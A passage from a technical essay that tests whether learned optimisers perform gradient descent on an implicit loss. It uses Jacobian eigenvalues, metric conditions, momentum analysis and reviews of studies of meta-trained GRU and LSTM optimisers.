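M = VᵀV, L̃ = −½(Vθ)ᵀD(Vθ).

This metric is constant, so letting the metric vary does not make any more linear rules count as gradient descent. Replacing the metric with a convex dissipation potential, the more general penalty on movement that described the tanh rule, does not help either. Renger and Schindler allow such potentials and get the same condition, because a smooth dissipation potential is approximately quadratic near the equilibrium.

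A linear update rule can have real eigenvalues and still not be gradient descent in any constant metric. The matrix [[−1, 1], [0, −1]] is an example. It has the eigenvalue −1 twice but only one independent eigenvector, and it involves no rotation. Changing the last entry to −1.01 gives two independent eigenvectors, which makes the rule gradient descent in some constant metric. But the eigenvectors are nearly parallel, so every such metric has a condition number of at least 40,000.

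A process can circulate to some extent and still pass the eigenvalue test. In an example from Renger and Schindler, a random process moves among three states more readily in one direction round the loop than in the other. The probabilities of the three states still approach equilibrium at real rates, 3 and 6, and they follow gradient descent on a quadratic function. Stronger circulation fails the test. When an agent always goes round three states in the same order and γ = 0.9, the Jacobian of TD(0) has eigenvalues −0.033 and −0.483 ± 0.260i. The complex pair rules out gradient descent under every metric that is continuous at the point where TD(0) converges, while the symmetry test ruled it out only for the Euclidean metric.

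The test applies only at fixed points. Elsewhere, the Jacobian J can have complex eigenvalues even if the update always follows the negative gradient. For example, suppose L = ½θ₁² + (3/2)θ₂² and the update is −s∇L, with learning rate s = e^(θ₁ − θ₂ − ⅔). At θ = (1, ⅓), J is [[−2, 1], [−1, −2]], which has eigenvalues −2 ± i. They are complex because the learning rate varies in the direction perpendicular to the gradient.

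For a learned optimiser, one would first have to run it until it settles, and use the average update if the gradients are noisy. Standard iterative methods can then estimate eigenvalues from products Jb. Small imaginary parts may be measurement error, because large networks have many directions of nearly equal curvature, and an error of size δ can turn two equal real eigenvalues into a complex pair with imaginary parts ±δ. Plain gradient descent on the same task is again a useful control.

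### A stricter test for a known loss

If the loss is known, for instance because we suspect that the rule descends the task loss itself, the fixed point gives more information. The equation J = −M⁻¹H then determines the metric completely:

M = −HJ⁻¹, at θ*,

provided that J is invertible. Away from fixed points, the update leaves most of the metric free. At a fixed point, the Jacobian and the Hessian determine every entry, and the result either is a metric or is not.

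Bárta, Chill and Fašangová left open in 2012 whether their metric extends to fixed points. Bílý (2014), in *Transformations of ODEs into gradient systems in stationary points*, looked for conditions for a continuous extension, and Brooks and Maas (2022), in *Characterisation of gradient flows for a given functional*, determined when a smooth metric exists. If H is invertible wherever ∇L is zero, and u and ∇L are smooth enough, the conditions are that L falls wherever ∇L is not zero, u is zero wherever ∇L is, and −HJ is symmetric and positive definite at the zeros of ∇L.

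The last condition can fail even if the loss falls along every trajectory. Let

L = ½(θ₁² + θ₂² + θ₁θ₂), u = (−θ₁, −4θ₂).

Then dL/dt = −(θ₁² + 2.5θ₁θ₂ + 4θ₂²), which is negative everywhere except at the origin. But −HJ is [[1, 2], [0.5, 4]], which is not symmetric, so no continuous metric makes this rule gradient descent on L near the minimum. The eigenvalues of J are −1 and −4, and the rule is ordinary gradient descent on a different loss, ½(θ₁² + 4θ₂²), so the test rules out only L.

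Surace and colleagues give a counterexample with a single parameter. The rule dx/dt = −x lowers x⁴ everywhere except at zero, but the only metric that would make it gradient descent on x⁴ is 4x³/x = 4x². That metric vanishes at x = 0, where every step would have zero length. This happens because x⁴ has no curvature at its minimum, but the rule still approaches the minimum at a speed proportional to the distance. With ½x² as the loss, the metric is 1 and never vanishes.

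The choice of loss can matter in the same way for random processes like the three-state one. Physicists often measure the approach to equilibrium by relative entropy, which compares the current probabilities with the final ones. Brooks and Maas report a result by Dietert that relative entropy can serve as the loss only if the process is reversible. The three-state process is not reversible, so it performs gradient descent on a quadratic function but not on its relative entropy.

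### Cycles and recurrence

If θ moves continuously and returns to an earlier point, no choice of loss and metric can make the whole path gradient descent, even if the metric changes discontinuously from point to point. Gradient descent would require the loss to fall at every moment, but the loss must have the same value whenever θ is at the same point.

With finite steps, gradient descent itself can cycle if the steps are too long. On the loss L(θ) = ½hθ² with step size α = 2/h, each update is exactly −α∇L, but it moves θ to −θ and leaves the loss unchanged. A cycle in an optimiser that takes finite steps, such as the eight-round cycle in federated averaging, therefore shows only that no function falls at every step.

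A cycle may occupy a small part of parameter space while the rest behaves normally. Consider a point in the plane at distance r from the origin, with

dr/dt = r(1 − r²),

while it turns about the origin at one radian per unit of time. Every run that does not start at the origin approaches the circle r = 1 and then goes round it forever. The function V = ¼(r² − 1)² falls at the rate r²(r² − 1)², which is positive except at the origin and on the circle. So there is a metric in which the motion everywhere else is gradient descent on V, although V has nothing to say about the motion round the circle.

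The metric becomes increasingly ill-conditioned as the run approaches the circle. Shoji and colleagues point out that as the update becomes perpendicular to the gradient, the smallest eigenvalue of the best-conditioned metric goes to zero while the others grow without limit. At r = 1.1, the angle ψ between the update and the negative gradient of V is 78 degrees and the condition number is at least 93. At r = 1.01, the condition number is at least 9,900.

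In 1978 Conley proved that this kind of division is possible for a very large class of systems. *The Fundamental Theorem of Dynamical Systems* (Lewis, 2025) gives a unified account. The theorem relies on a broad notion of recurrence called chain recurrence. A point θ is chain recurrent if a path can return to it by following the rule with small jumps along the way, however small the jumps are required to be. Fixed points and cycles are chain recurrent, and so are some points that no run visits twice.

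Every run of a system can converge even though the system has no strict Lyapunov function. One example is motion round a closed track at speed 1 − cos φ, where φ is the angle. The speed is zero only at φ = 0, so every run converges to that point. But a tiny jump past it starts another lap, so the entire track is chain recurrent. A strict Lyapunov function would have to be continuous and fall all the way round, which is impossible because a lap starts and ends at the same point.

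Conley's theorem provides a complete Lyapunov function, whose value strictly decreases along trajectories outside the chain recurrent set and stays constant along every trajectory within it. Two chain recurrent points have the same value exactly when each can be reached from the other by following the motion with arbitrarily small jumps. Lewis proves that such a function exists both for continuous motion and for repeated application of any continuous map, on spaces that include ordinary parameter space. Lewis also reports that Hafstein and Suhr showed in 2021 that the function can be smooth when the motion follows a smooth differential equation.

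Thus every continuous rule without memory descends some function outside its recurrent set, so the size of that set is more informative than whether such a function exists. If a rule only ever settles at isolated fixed points, the recurrent set may consist of just those points. If it rotates about the origin without moving inward, the recurrent set is the whole plane and the complete Lyapunov function is constant. Lewis also warns that motion within the recurrent set can be extremely complicated. A finite run of a learned optimiser can reveal a cycle but can't rule one out.

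### Momentum

For an optimiser with memory, the tests have to apply to z = (θ, s), because θ alone does not determine the update. Heavy-ball momentum is the simplest case. It keeps a velocity v and makes the updates

vₜ₊₁ = βvₜ − α∇L(θₜ), θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + vₜ₊₁,

where α is the step size and β, between 0 and 1, sets how much velocity survives each step. Take a single parameter with L = ½hθ², where h is the curvature. The new pair (θ, v) is then a matrix T times the old one, with

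T = [[1 − αh, β], [−αh, β]].

The sum of its diagonal entries is 1 + β − αh and its determinant is β, so its eigenvalues are

λ = ½[(1 + β − αh) ± √((1 + β − αh)² − 4β)].

The eigenvalues λ of T are complex exactly when (1 + β − αh)² < 4β. The update is the change in z over one step, so its Jacobian is T − I. The eigenvalues of this Jacobian are λ − 1, which are complex in the same cases.

With the common setting β = 0.9 and with αh = 0.1, the left side is 3.24 and the right side is 3.6, so the eigenvalues of T are complex, at 0.9 ± 0.3i. Starting from θ = 1 at rest, the run passes the minimum on the fifth step and turns back near −0.60 after nine steps. A full rotation in the (θ, v) plane takes about 19.5 steps and shrinks the displacement to 36 per cent of its size. Near the minimum, no continuous metric on the plane makes this gradient descent on any implicit loss in θ and v. Adding state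 variables that only record what happens would not remove these eigenvalues.

This failure is typical. For β = 0.9, the eigenvalues are complex whenever αh lies between 0.0026 and 3.797, which covers nearly all the values for which the method converges, since it diverges above 3.8. In a model with many parameters and a quadratic loss, each principal direction of H behaves like a separate one-parameter problem, so the method fails the test if even one direction is in this range. It also fails at the lower boundary, where the eigenvalues are equal but T has only one independent eigenvector.

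With the velocity included, the theorem of Shoji and colleagues does cover momentum away from the resting point, but even there the task loss plus the energy of motion is not a suitable implicit loss. Bárta's own example with eigenvalues −1 ± i shows why. In terms of position x and velocity v, it is a damped spring:

dx/dt = v, dv/dt = −2x − 2v.

The energy 2x² + v² falls at the rate 4v². It stops falling for an instant when the spring reaches its furthest point, where v is zero, although the spring has not settled. The update is then perpendicular to the gradient of the energy, which is impossible for gradient descent under any metric. Adding a small multiple of xv to the energy fixes this. For example, 2x² + v² + xv falls at the rate 2x² + 2xv + 3v², which is positive everywhere except at the origin. The implicit loss therefore has to mix position with velocity away from the origin, and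 at the origin there is still no suitable metric.

The term "gradient system" can be confusing because it also has a weaker meaning that does not require a metric. *Global Well-Posedness and Asymptotic Behavior of Energy-Damped Subquintic Wave Equations* (2026) calls a damped wave equation a "gradient dynamical system" because its energy never rises and stays constant only in a stationary state. Momentum on a bowl-shaped loss is a gradient system in this sense, even though its energy can stop falling for an instant.

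Researchers have found momentum in trained optimisers, so a learned rule may well fail the eigenvalue test because it uses momentum. Complex eigenvalues therefore don't show that the rule has departed from the task loss.

### Requirements that make the question harder

Restricting the metric can also make the question non-trivial again. Surace and colleagues note that a principle can be useful here even if it does not fully determine the metric. Different restrictions exclude different rules.

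Requiring the metric to be constant excludes no linear rule that passes the eigenvalue test, but it restricts nonlinear rules heavily. The product MJ has to be symmetric at every θ with the same M, so J must have real eigenvalues everywhere, not only at fixed points. This excludes the rule with the learning rate e^(θ₁ − θ₂ − ⅔), even though that rule always steps along the negative gradient of the task loss. The symmetry of MJ gives ½N(N − 1) equations at each θ for the ½N(N + 1) independent entries of M. With three or more parameters, the Jacobians at two points are therefore generally enough to show that no constant metric exists.

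A diagonal metric gives each parameter its own learning rate, which may vary with θ, but allows no cross-talk. In the example of Surace and colleagues, cross-talk would mean that neighbouring synapses affect each other's changes. At a fixed point, a diagonal metric with entries mᵢ requires

mᵢJᵢⱼ = mⱼJⱼᵢ.

Since the mᵢ are positive, Jᵢⱼ and Jⱼᵢ must have the same sign or both be zero. For any three parameters, multiplying the equations around the loop cancels the mᵢ and gives J₁₂J₂₃J₃₁ = J₁₃J₃₂J₂₁, which we can check without knowing the metric. In heavy-ball momentum, the off-diagonal entries are β, the effect of velocity on θ, and −αh, the effect of θ on velocity. These have opposite signs whenever h is positive, so momentum is then not gradient descent under any diagonal metric on (θ, v), even at settings where the eigenvalues are real.

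A bound on the metric's condition number κ limits how far the update can turn away from steepest descent. For a given loss, the angle ψ is at most 55 degrees if κ ≤ 10 and at most 79 degrees if κ ≤ 100. Both bounds exclude blind search in a large model and the neighbourhood of a cycle like the one above, but they allow the spiral, whose condition number is 5.83 everywhere except the origin, unless we also require the metric to be continuous there. The condition number also depends on the choice of units. With β = 0.9 and αh = 0.002, momentum has real eigenvalues and a constant metric, whose condition number is at least about 1,360. Measuring velocity in units 21 times smaller reduces that minimum to 14.

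The condition number is also only a ratio, so it misses a metric that shrinks to zero in all directions at once, as 4x² does. A lower bound m on the eigenvalues themselves avoids this. Since L̃ falls at the rate uᵀMu, which is at least m|u|², any run then satisfies

∫|u|² dt ≤ [L̃(start) − L̃(end)]/m.

An optimiser that descends an implicit loss must lower that loss whenever it moves. A run that keeps circling at a steady speed would eventually need the loss to fall by more than any finite amount, even if it never exactly repeated its path.

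The last restriction is to require one form of metric for all tasks. The strictest version requires the same matrix for every task. If all N parameters are also interchangeable, as Surace and colleagues propose for neurons of one type, a constant metric must have the form aI + bJ, where I is the identity matrix and J is the matrix of ones. This leaves only a and b to choose and excludes any rule that permanently favours some parameters over others.

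Momentum fails the strict version even when its eigenvalues are real. Write M = [[a, b], [b, c]] for the metric on (θ, v). MJ is symmetric if

aβ − b(1 − β) = −αh(b + c).

For the same M to work at two different curvatures, both sides must be zero, so c = −b and b = aβ/(1 − β). Then c is negative, so M is not a metric. M can still depend on h through a fixed formula, as it does in Newton's method, which uses the Hessian. Such a formula could be tested on a learned optimiser by fitting it on some tasks and checking on others whether the Jacobian of Mu is symmetric. The formula must not use the update or the gradient freely, because the tailored metric diag(∂ᵢL/φ(∂ᵢL)) would then be allowed.

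## What trained optimisers have been found to do

Researchers have found momentum, gradient clipping, learning-rate schedules and learning rates that adapt to the gradient in trained optimisers. The detailed evidence comes from small recurrent networks studied between 2020 and 2023. None of these studies measured the asymmetry of the Jacobian J, but they describe each mechanism precisely enough for us to apply the tests to it.

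### Four optimisers taken apart

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, meta-trained a separate optimiser for each of four tasks:

- random linear regression problems
- the Rosenbrock function, a standard test function of two parameters with a curved valley
- a network with 8,577 parameters that separates two interlocking crescents of points
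- a convolutional network with 82,250 parameters that classifies MNIST digits

Only the MNIST gradients were noisy, because they came from minibatches of 100 images. Each optimiser was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a relative of the LSTM, and its only input was the gradient. As in the design of Andrychowicz and colleagues, a separate copy ran for each parameter. If s is the state of one copy and g is the partial derivative it receives, then

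sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, gₜ), θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + w·sₜ₊₁,

where meta-training sets both F and the readout weights w.

The meta-objective was the average task loss over a run of 200 steps. By this measure, each GRU beat momentum, Adam and RMSProp (a rule that divides each gradient by a running average of its size) on its own task, even though those three used the best settings out of 2,500 combinations. The choice of meta-objective mattered on regression, where momentum was still lowering the loss late in the run but the GRU scored better because its loss was lower early on.

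Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed the results with two tools. The first, an update function, shows how the change in a parameter depends on the gradient g when the state is held fixed. For gradient descent it is a straight line through the origin whose slope is the learning rate. Clipping flattens the ends of the line, momentum shifts the whole line up or down, and RMSProp changes its slope. The second tool is a linear approximation of F around the points where the state stops changing when the gradient is held constant.

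### Clipping, including a kind that slopes backwards

The update functions flattened for large gradients, by an amount that depended on the task. On regression, nearly all gradients fell in the linear part. On the Rosenbrock function, many more fell in the flat part, perhaps because this clipping allows a high learning rate in the valley without divergence when a step lands on the steep walls.

If the state is fixed and the update is zero at g = 0, this is the same case as the tanh rule, which generally fails the symmetry test in the ordinary metric but passes in a metric chosen to suit it. At a minimum of the loss, it also passes in the ordinary metric, because J = −φ′(0)H there, which is symmetric.

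On MNIST, the update function sloped backwards instead of levelling off, so beyond a certain size a larger gradient produced a smaller step. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found this with several random seeds but could not say what purpose it served, if any. The earlier rule φ(g) = g/(1 + g²) has the same shape, and it fits a tailored metric but no convex cost of movement.

The one-parameter case shows how the implicit loss changes. With L = ½θ², this rule is ordinary gradient descent on

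L̃ = ½ ln(1 + θ²),

which has the same minimum but is much flatter far away. Runs that start at θ = 2 and θ = 4 at first move apart, because their speeds are 0.40 and 0.24, while gradient descent on L would bring them together. Statisticians know this L̃ as the Cauchy loss and use it to limit the influence of outliers. Since MNIST was the only task with noisy gradients, the optimiser may have learned to discount gradients that are mostly noise, but this is a conjecture.

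### Learning rates that depend on the state

To see how the GRUs adapted their learning rates, Maheswaranathan and colleagues held the gradient g constant at a range of values. The state settled at a different point for each value. On the first three tasks these points formed an S-shaped curve, with g = 0 in the middle and large positive and negative gradients at the two ends. The update function became shallower towards the ends, so a series of large gradients lowers the learning rate, as in RMSProp, but by a different mechanism. The lowest rates on the curve were close to the best fixed rate for momentum. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suggest that momentum needs a rate low enough for the occasional large gradient, while the GRU can raise its rate when gradients are small.

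If we freeze the optimiser's state and ignore clipping, the update is −D∇L plus a constant, where D is a diagonal matrix of learning rates. Then J = −DH, which is generally asymmetric if the rates differ. With H = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and rates of 1 and 0.1, the asymmetry score A is 0.08. In the metric D⁻¹, the −D∇L part is exactly gradient descent on the task loss. But D depends on recent gradients through the optimiser's state, so two runs can reach the same θ with different metrics.

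The S-curve also gives a rule without memory. Let s*(g) be the point where the state settles when the gradient is g. If the parameters move slowly compared with the state, the optimiser behaves approximately like

φ(g) = w·s*(g).

If this φ has the opposite sign to g, the slow motion descends the task loss. (The sign is reversed because φ here is the change in the parameter.)

On MNIST, the state could settle anywhere along a line of points even when g = 0, and the learning rate varied along the line. Weights had higher average learning rates than biases, and within each type, later layers had higher rates than earlier ones. Biases had larger gradients than the weights in the later layers, which may be how the GRU distinguished them, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation. Any implicit loss on (θ, s) would have to be constant along the line, because neither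 θ nor s changes there.

Mittal and colleagues point out that learned optimisers receive only first-order information and so cannot easily reproduce Newton's method. A GRU that processes each parameter separately can give each one its own learning rate, but it cannot directly apply a metric that mixes parameters.

### Schedules

When Maheswaranathan and colleagues fed the GRU only zeros, the learning rate still rose and then fell on regression and MNIST. The state moved from its initial value to its resting point in directions orthogonal to the readout w, so the slope of the update function changed but the parameters did not. The other two tasks produced no clear learning-rate schedule.

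An update −η(t)∇L is a gradient at every moment, but the field depends on time. One can remove this dependence by adding a clock c to the parameters:

dθ/dt = −η(c)∇L, dc/dt = −c.

Together, θ and the clock c follow gradient descent on L(θ) + ½c², in a metric that multiplies squared distances in θ by 1/η(c) and leaves distances in c unchanged. The extra term in the implicit loss measures how much of the schedule remains and is unrelated to the task. The construction fails if the learning rate ends at zero, because every θ is then a resting point once the clock stops, and the metric becomes infinite.

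### Momentum with several timescales

Near a resting point of the state, the GRU is approximately linear, and its state splits into independent modes. Each mode follows

vⱼ ← βⱼvⱼ − αⱼg,

which is heavy-ball momentum with its own timescale and learning rate. On the first three tasks one or two modes did most of the work, while on MNIST several contributed. One optimiser for regression had recovered momentum almost perfectly. Its main mode had the same β and α as the best-tuned momentum rule, and that mode alone reproduced the behaviour of the full GRU. With more meta-training, the GRU began to outperform momentum.

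Maheswaranathan and colleagues plotted the eigenvalues βⱼ in the complex plane and took their magnitudes as timescales. These eigenvalues describe the state alone, with g held at zero. The test for gradient descent requires the eigenvalues of the combined system, in which the state moves θ and θ changes the gradient. The two sets can differ, as in the earlier momentum example, where a state with the single real eigenvalue 0.9 produced the combined eigenvalues 0.9 ± 0.3i.

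The quantities they extracted are nevertheless sufficient for the test. Consider a principal direction of H with curvature h, where g = hθ, and suppose that one step multiplies θ and every vⱼ by λ. Then (λ − βⱼ)vⱼ = −αⱼhθ, and the change in θ is the sum of the new vⱼ, so

λ − 1 = −hλ Σⱼ αⱼ/(λ − βⱼ).

With one mode, this equation reduces to heavy-ball momentum. The general equation holds for any optimiser of this design when the states of all parameters converge to the same point, as they did on the first three tasks. Near a minimum, then, clipping, schedules and adaptation have no effect on the update, and any rotation comes from the momentum modes.

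Extra modes can remove the rotation. Adding a second mode that is a plain gradient step (β = 0, αh = 0.7) to the mode with β = 0.9 and αh = 0.1 makes the eigenvalues 0.73, 0.37 and 0, which are all real. But in a direction with a tenth of the curvature, the same optimiser has the complex eigenvalues 0.91 ± 0.09i, so it still rotates. A task with a wide range of curvatures is therefore likely to produce rotation in at least one direction.

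The GRU that recovered tuned momentum probably fails the test in every direction. The classical formula for the fastest momentum on a quadratic puts αh at (1 − √β)² in the flattest direction and at (1 + √β)² in the steepest. The eigenvalues are complex between these two values, so all directions in between rotate, and at both ends an eigenvector is missing. On this task, the more closely meta-training reproduces classical momentum, the less the optimiser behaves like gradient descent near the minimum. Tuning for the average loss over 200 steps could, however, lead to somewhat different settings from the classical formula.

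### Updates that break the symmetries of the loss

Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata (2023), in *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers*, came closer to testing directly whether the updates are gradients. They used the fact that some changes to a network's parameters leave its outputs unchanged. For example, adding the same number to every bias in a softmax output layer has no effect on the predicted probabilities. The loss stays the same, so the entries of the gradient for these biases must sum to zero. In general, if a small change in the direction ξ leaves the loss unchanged, then

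ξ·∇L = 0.

They also used two other symmetries. In a network with Leaky ReLU units, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change the network's output. With batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's input, the overall size of the unit's incoming weights doesn't affect the output.

Sobotka and colleagues meta-trained an LSTM optimiser on MNIST classifiers with 20 hidden units, in runs of up to 200 steps. They measured |ξ·u| for its updates and for those of stochastic gradient descent with momentum, Adam and Lion. Lion, a rule found by an automated search over programs in 2023, moves every parameter by the same amount, in a direction given by the sign of a mixture of gradient and momentum. The LSTM mostly broke the constraints by more than gradient descent and Adam did, especially in the first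 steps, when its loss fell fastest. Lion's deviations grew more slowly but ended up larger.

In the ordinary metric, this result rules out gradient descent on any implicit loss that depends only on the network's outputs, because every such loss has the same symmetries as the task loss. An implicit loss that also depends directly on the weights, as weight decay does, could still produce these updates. So could gradient descent in a different metric M, where the constraint becomes ξᵀMu = 0. Suppose the gradient for three output biases is (0.2, 0.3, −0.5), which sums to zero. A rule that uses only the signs makes the update (−1, −1, 1), which lowers the task loss at a rate of 1 but sums to −1, so it breaks the constraint for the ordinary metric.

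When Sobotka and colleagues added a penalty on |ξ·u| to meta-training, the resulting optimisers were much slower, including on most architectures not used in meta-training. Mixing Lion's updates into those of gradient descent increased both the deviations and the speed of training. The researchers conclude that the freedom to break the constraints is important to the optimiser's performance. But |ξ·u| also grows with the length of the update, and the LSTM's first updates were larger than those of any optimiser it was compared with. The penalty therefore discourages large steps as well as unusual directions. A penalty on |ξ·u|/(|ξ||u|) would separate the two effects.

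They also suggest that the LSTM moves more nearly along the loss contours than a gradient step would. If so, the angle ψ between the update and the negative gradient should be close to 90 degrees. They did not report ψ, and a large |ξ·u| does not determine it.

The noise in the LSTM's updates (the differences between its minibatch updates and its full-batch update) had fewer extreme values than the noise in the gradients, as one would expect from clipping. But its updates varied more between minibatches than the other optimisers' updates, judging by the largest eigenvalue of their covariance. On two of the three architectures, the training loss began to rise after about 500 steps, so from then on the LSTM's updates were not gradient descent on the task loss under any metric.

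### Stability without symmetry

Harrison and colleagues studied eigenvalues of the parameter motion itself, in a simple linear optimiser with the update

u = −(αI + P)∇L.

The designers choose α, and meta-training determines the matrix P. On a quadratic loss, J = −(αI + P)H. If αI + P is symmetric and positive definite, the rule is gradient descent on the task loss in the metric (αI + P)⁻¹, but nothing in the design makes P symmetric. The designers describe the eigenvalues of I + J as moving towards the real line as α increases, which implies that some of them are not real at smaller α. A rule with such eigenvalues fails the eigenvalue test. This is the closest thing in these studies to a direct observation of rotation, but it comes from an illustration with a linear rule.

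Their main concern was stability, which depends only on whether the eigenvalues of I + J all have magnitude below 1. Take H = I and let P be the rotation [[0, −0.5], [0.5, 0]]. With α = 0, the eigenvalues are 1 ± 0.5i and the run spirals outwards. With α = 0.5, they are 0.5 ± 0.5i and the run converges, turning 45 degrees at every step. The added gradient term stabilises the optimiser without making it gradient descent in any continuous metric.

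Harrison and colleagues state a theorem that the optimiser is stable if P is diagonalisable and has real eigenvalues between −α and 2/λ_max(H) − α, where λ_max(H) is the largest eigenvalue of H. These conditions are not sufficient. With α = 0, P = [[0.5, −5], [0, 1]] and H = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]], all of them hold, but the eigenvalues of I + J are 1.5 ± 0.35i and the run diverges. The theorem is correct if P is symmetric, as most hand-designed preconditioners are.

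Harrison and colleagues designed an optimiser called STAR. It adds an update based on Adam and momentum to the output of a network with about 200 weights, divides the network's output by a running measure of gradient size, and applies strong weight decay to the network's own weights during meta-training. After meta-training on one small image classifier for 2,000 steps at a time, STAR with suitable weight decay could train a transformer with 175 times as many parameters. The version without these changes diverged on all four of the unfamiliar tasks they highlight. STAR's hand-designed term pulls the update towards descent on the task loss, but the network's contribution can still point uphill or rotate.

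### The optimisers of 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no comparable analysis of the current systems. In Celo2, Moudgil and colleagues build in by hand much of what the GRUs had to learn, so the network mainly learns how to combine its inputs. Their experiments on a 30-million-parameter language model support this design. In a simpler version without orthogonalisation, normalising the output reduced the validation loss from 3.96 to 3.81, while letting the network also predict a step size raised it to 3.90.

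Celo2 was also compared with Muon on a model with 124 million parameters. Muon orthogonalises ordinary momentum, whereas Celo2 orthogonalises the output of its learned network, and in one version this was the only difference. The final losses were 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon. The learned part therefore made almost no difference to the final loss, although its individual updates may have been quite different from Muon's.

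Orthogonalisation replaces the singular values of the update matrix, which measure its strength in different directions, with values close to 1. Orthogonalising the gradient itself always gives a downhill step, but orthogonalising a learned optimiser's output can turn a downhill step into an uphill one. Suppose the gradient is diag(1, −5) and the network outputs diag(10, 1). Subtracting this output would lower the loss at a rate of 5. Orthogonalisation turns it into diag(1, 1), and subtracting that raises the loss at a rate of 4.

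Normalisation also keeps the steps for a weight matrix the same size however small the gradient becomes. Celo2 without weight decay therefore does not come to rest at a minimum, and there is no fixed point at which to apply the eigenvalue test. Training settles because the user's schedule reduces the step size to zero.

Huang and colleagues found that, in the imitation stage of meta-training, Adam was the best expert for a network that treats each parameter separately and Muon was the best for Celo2. Imitating the direction of the expert's update mattered more than imitating its size, and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 worked best. Comparing the learned rule's update with the expert's at the same θ could show what the rest of meta-training has added.

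*Reactive Optimizers* (2026) describes a pretrained AI agent that inspects a training run and rewrites the optimiser's code while the run continues. The agent has no meta-training for this. Between rewrites, the code defines an ordinary update rule and the tests apply to it, but no single field u(θ) describes the whole run.

### The verdict on each mechanism

The table takes each mechanism separately and assumes plain gradient descent otherwise. Momentum is tested on θ and velocity together.

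| Mechanism | Ordinary metric | Some metric, with the task loss as L̃ | At a fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft clipping | Fails where parameters interact | Passes | Passes |
| Clipping that slopes backwards | Fails where parameters interact | Passes if the update keeps its sign | Passes |
| Adaptive or per-layer learning rates | Usually fails if the rates differ | Passes, but adaptive rates put the metric in the state | Passes |
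| Learning-rate schedule | Passes at each moment | Passes, with a metric that depends on time | Passes if the final rate is above zero |
| Momentum | Fails | Fails whenever θ coasts uphill | Fails if any direction rotates |
| Orthogonalised learned output | Usually fails | No guarantee | No fixed point without weight decay |

### An experiment to measure asymmetry and rotation

The missing measurement can be made on existing optimisers. Maheswaranathan and colleagues released the weights of their GRUs, and the regression and Rosenbrock tasks are small enough that the full Jacobian of parameters and state can be computed.

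1. **Freeze the optimiser.** Fix its weights φ and switch off any external schedule or weight decay. Use the full gradient of the task loss, or the same minibatch for every evaluation in a draw.

2. **Choose the state.** Copying the state from one moment of a run and holding it fixed gives a field u(θ). Classical momentum then adds only a constant vector, which does not affect J, so any asymmetry comes from clipping, unequal learning rates or something unknown. Letting the state settle separately at each θ gives the memoryless rule from the S-curve. To detect rotation, let the parameters and state evolve together.

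3. **Estimate the asymmetry.** At points along each run, compute A for the frozen and the settled state, using random vectors for the larger networks. Put gradient descent and the tanh rule through the same code, since their correct scores are known. Record the angle ψ at the same points.

4. **Compute eigenvalues at fixed points.** Let the run settle and find the eigenvalues of the combined Jacobian. On the first three tasks they should match the formula for several momentum modes, so a mismatch would indicate an error. On MNIST the states of different parameters can settle at different points, and the formula no longer applies. For Celo2, this step would require a version without orthogonalisation and normalisation.

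5. **Repeat across tasks and stages of meta-training.** Include tasks unlike those in meta-training, several random seeds, and checkpoints from the start of meta-training onwards. The checkpoints would show whether meta-training makes the field more or less symmetric.

The earlier findings imply that, with the state frozen at its initial value, A should be close to zero on regression, where the update function is nearly straight. It should be clearly higher at points on the Rosenbrock function where only one of the two gradients is large enough to be clipped. A high value of A on regression would mean that the optimiser has a mechanism that the update functions did not reveal.

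## Recovering the implicit loss, and how far the updates determine it

Measuring a trained optimiser's asymmetry would show whether an implicit loss exists in the ordinary metric, but not what that loss is. If the asymmetry is zero, we can find the loss at any θ by integrating the updates along a path to θ. Trained rules will rarely have exactly zero asymmetry, so we also need methods that work despite some rotation, or that use other information, such as the rule's formula or the points where its runs end.

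### Separating a gradient from a rotation

The Helmholtz–Hodge decomposition splits a vector field into two parts,

u = −∇L̃ + r,

where r has zero divergence: Σᵢ ∂rᵢ/∂θᵢ = 0. Motion along r alone can stir a cloud of points but cannot compress it. Taking the divergence of both sides removes r and leaves an equation for L̃:

Σᵢ ∂²L̃/∂θᵢ² = −tr J.

The split computes a loss and a remainder from the trace of J throughout a region and conditions at the region's boundary. For the inward spiral, it gives L̃ = ½|θ|² and r = (−θ₂, θ₁), as one would hope.

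The split can also mislead. Every run of the rule

u = (−θ₁ + 4θ₂, −θ₂)

converges to the origin. Splitting its Jacobian into symmetric and antisymmetric parts gives L̃ = ½(θ₁² + θ₂²) − 2θ₁θ₂, which has a saddle at the origin and falls without limit along the line θ₁ = θ₂. Anyone who relied on this loss would predict that most runs diverge. An equally valid split has L̃ = ½(θ₁² + θ₂²) and r = (4θ₂, 0), because we can move any function whose second derivatives sum to zero, such as θ₁θ₂, from one part to the other. This loss has its minimum in the right place, but at (1, 1) the rule increases it. The boundary conditions decide between the splits, and nothing about an optimiser supplies them.

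With more than a few parameters, solving the equation on a grid is out of the question, but a neural network can approximate the solution. Let the network compute a single number L̃(θ), and train it to minimise the average of

|u(θ) + ∇L̃(θ)|²

over a sample of parameter settings. The inputs are the updates at those settings, and the outputs are a loss and a leftover error. If the settings have density p, the best possible fit leaves a remainder r for which pr, rather than r, has zero divergence. The recovered loss therefore depends on where one sampled. For the spiral, with points spread evenly in all directions, the best fit is again ½|θ|², and it leaves half of the average squared length of u unexplained.

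If all the samples come from a single run, the error can vanish even for the spiral, because the spiral never crosses its own path. The error is therefore informative only at points away from the training runs. Training a second network to supply the metric would make the error much less informative, since any rule that steadily lowers some function can be fitted by choosing a suitable metric.

### A learned preference for small weights

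Resting points require much less data. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, ran a learned optimiser on a loss with a whole line of minima,

L(x, y) = ½(x − y)².

The learned optimiser was meta-trained on about 6,000 tasks and scored by its loss on validation data. An experiment then tested whether it preferred some solutions over others that were equally good, using a loss whose minima were all the points on the line x = y. From many starting points, Adam went to the nearest point on the line. The learned optimiser also approached the line, but it moved towards (0, 0) as well, as if the loss included a penalty on the size of each parameter.

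A squared-norm penalty would explain this end point. Let

L̃ = ½(x − y)² + (λ/2)(x² + y²).

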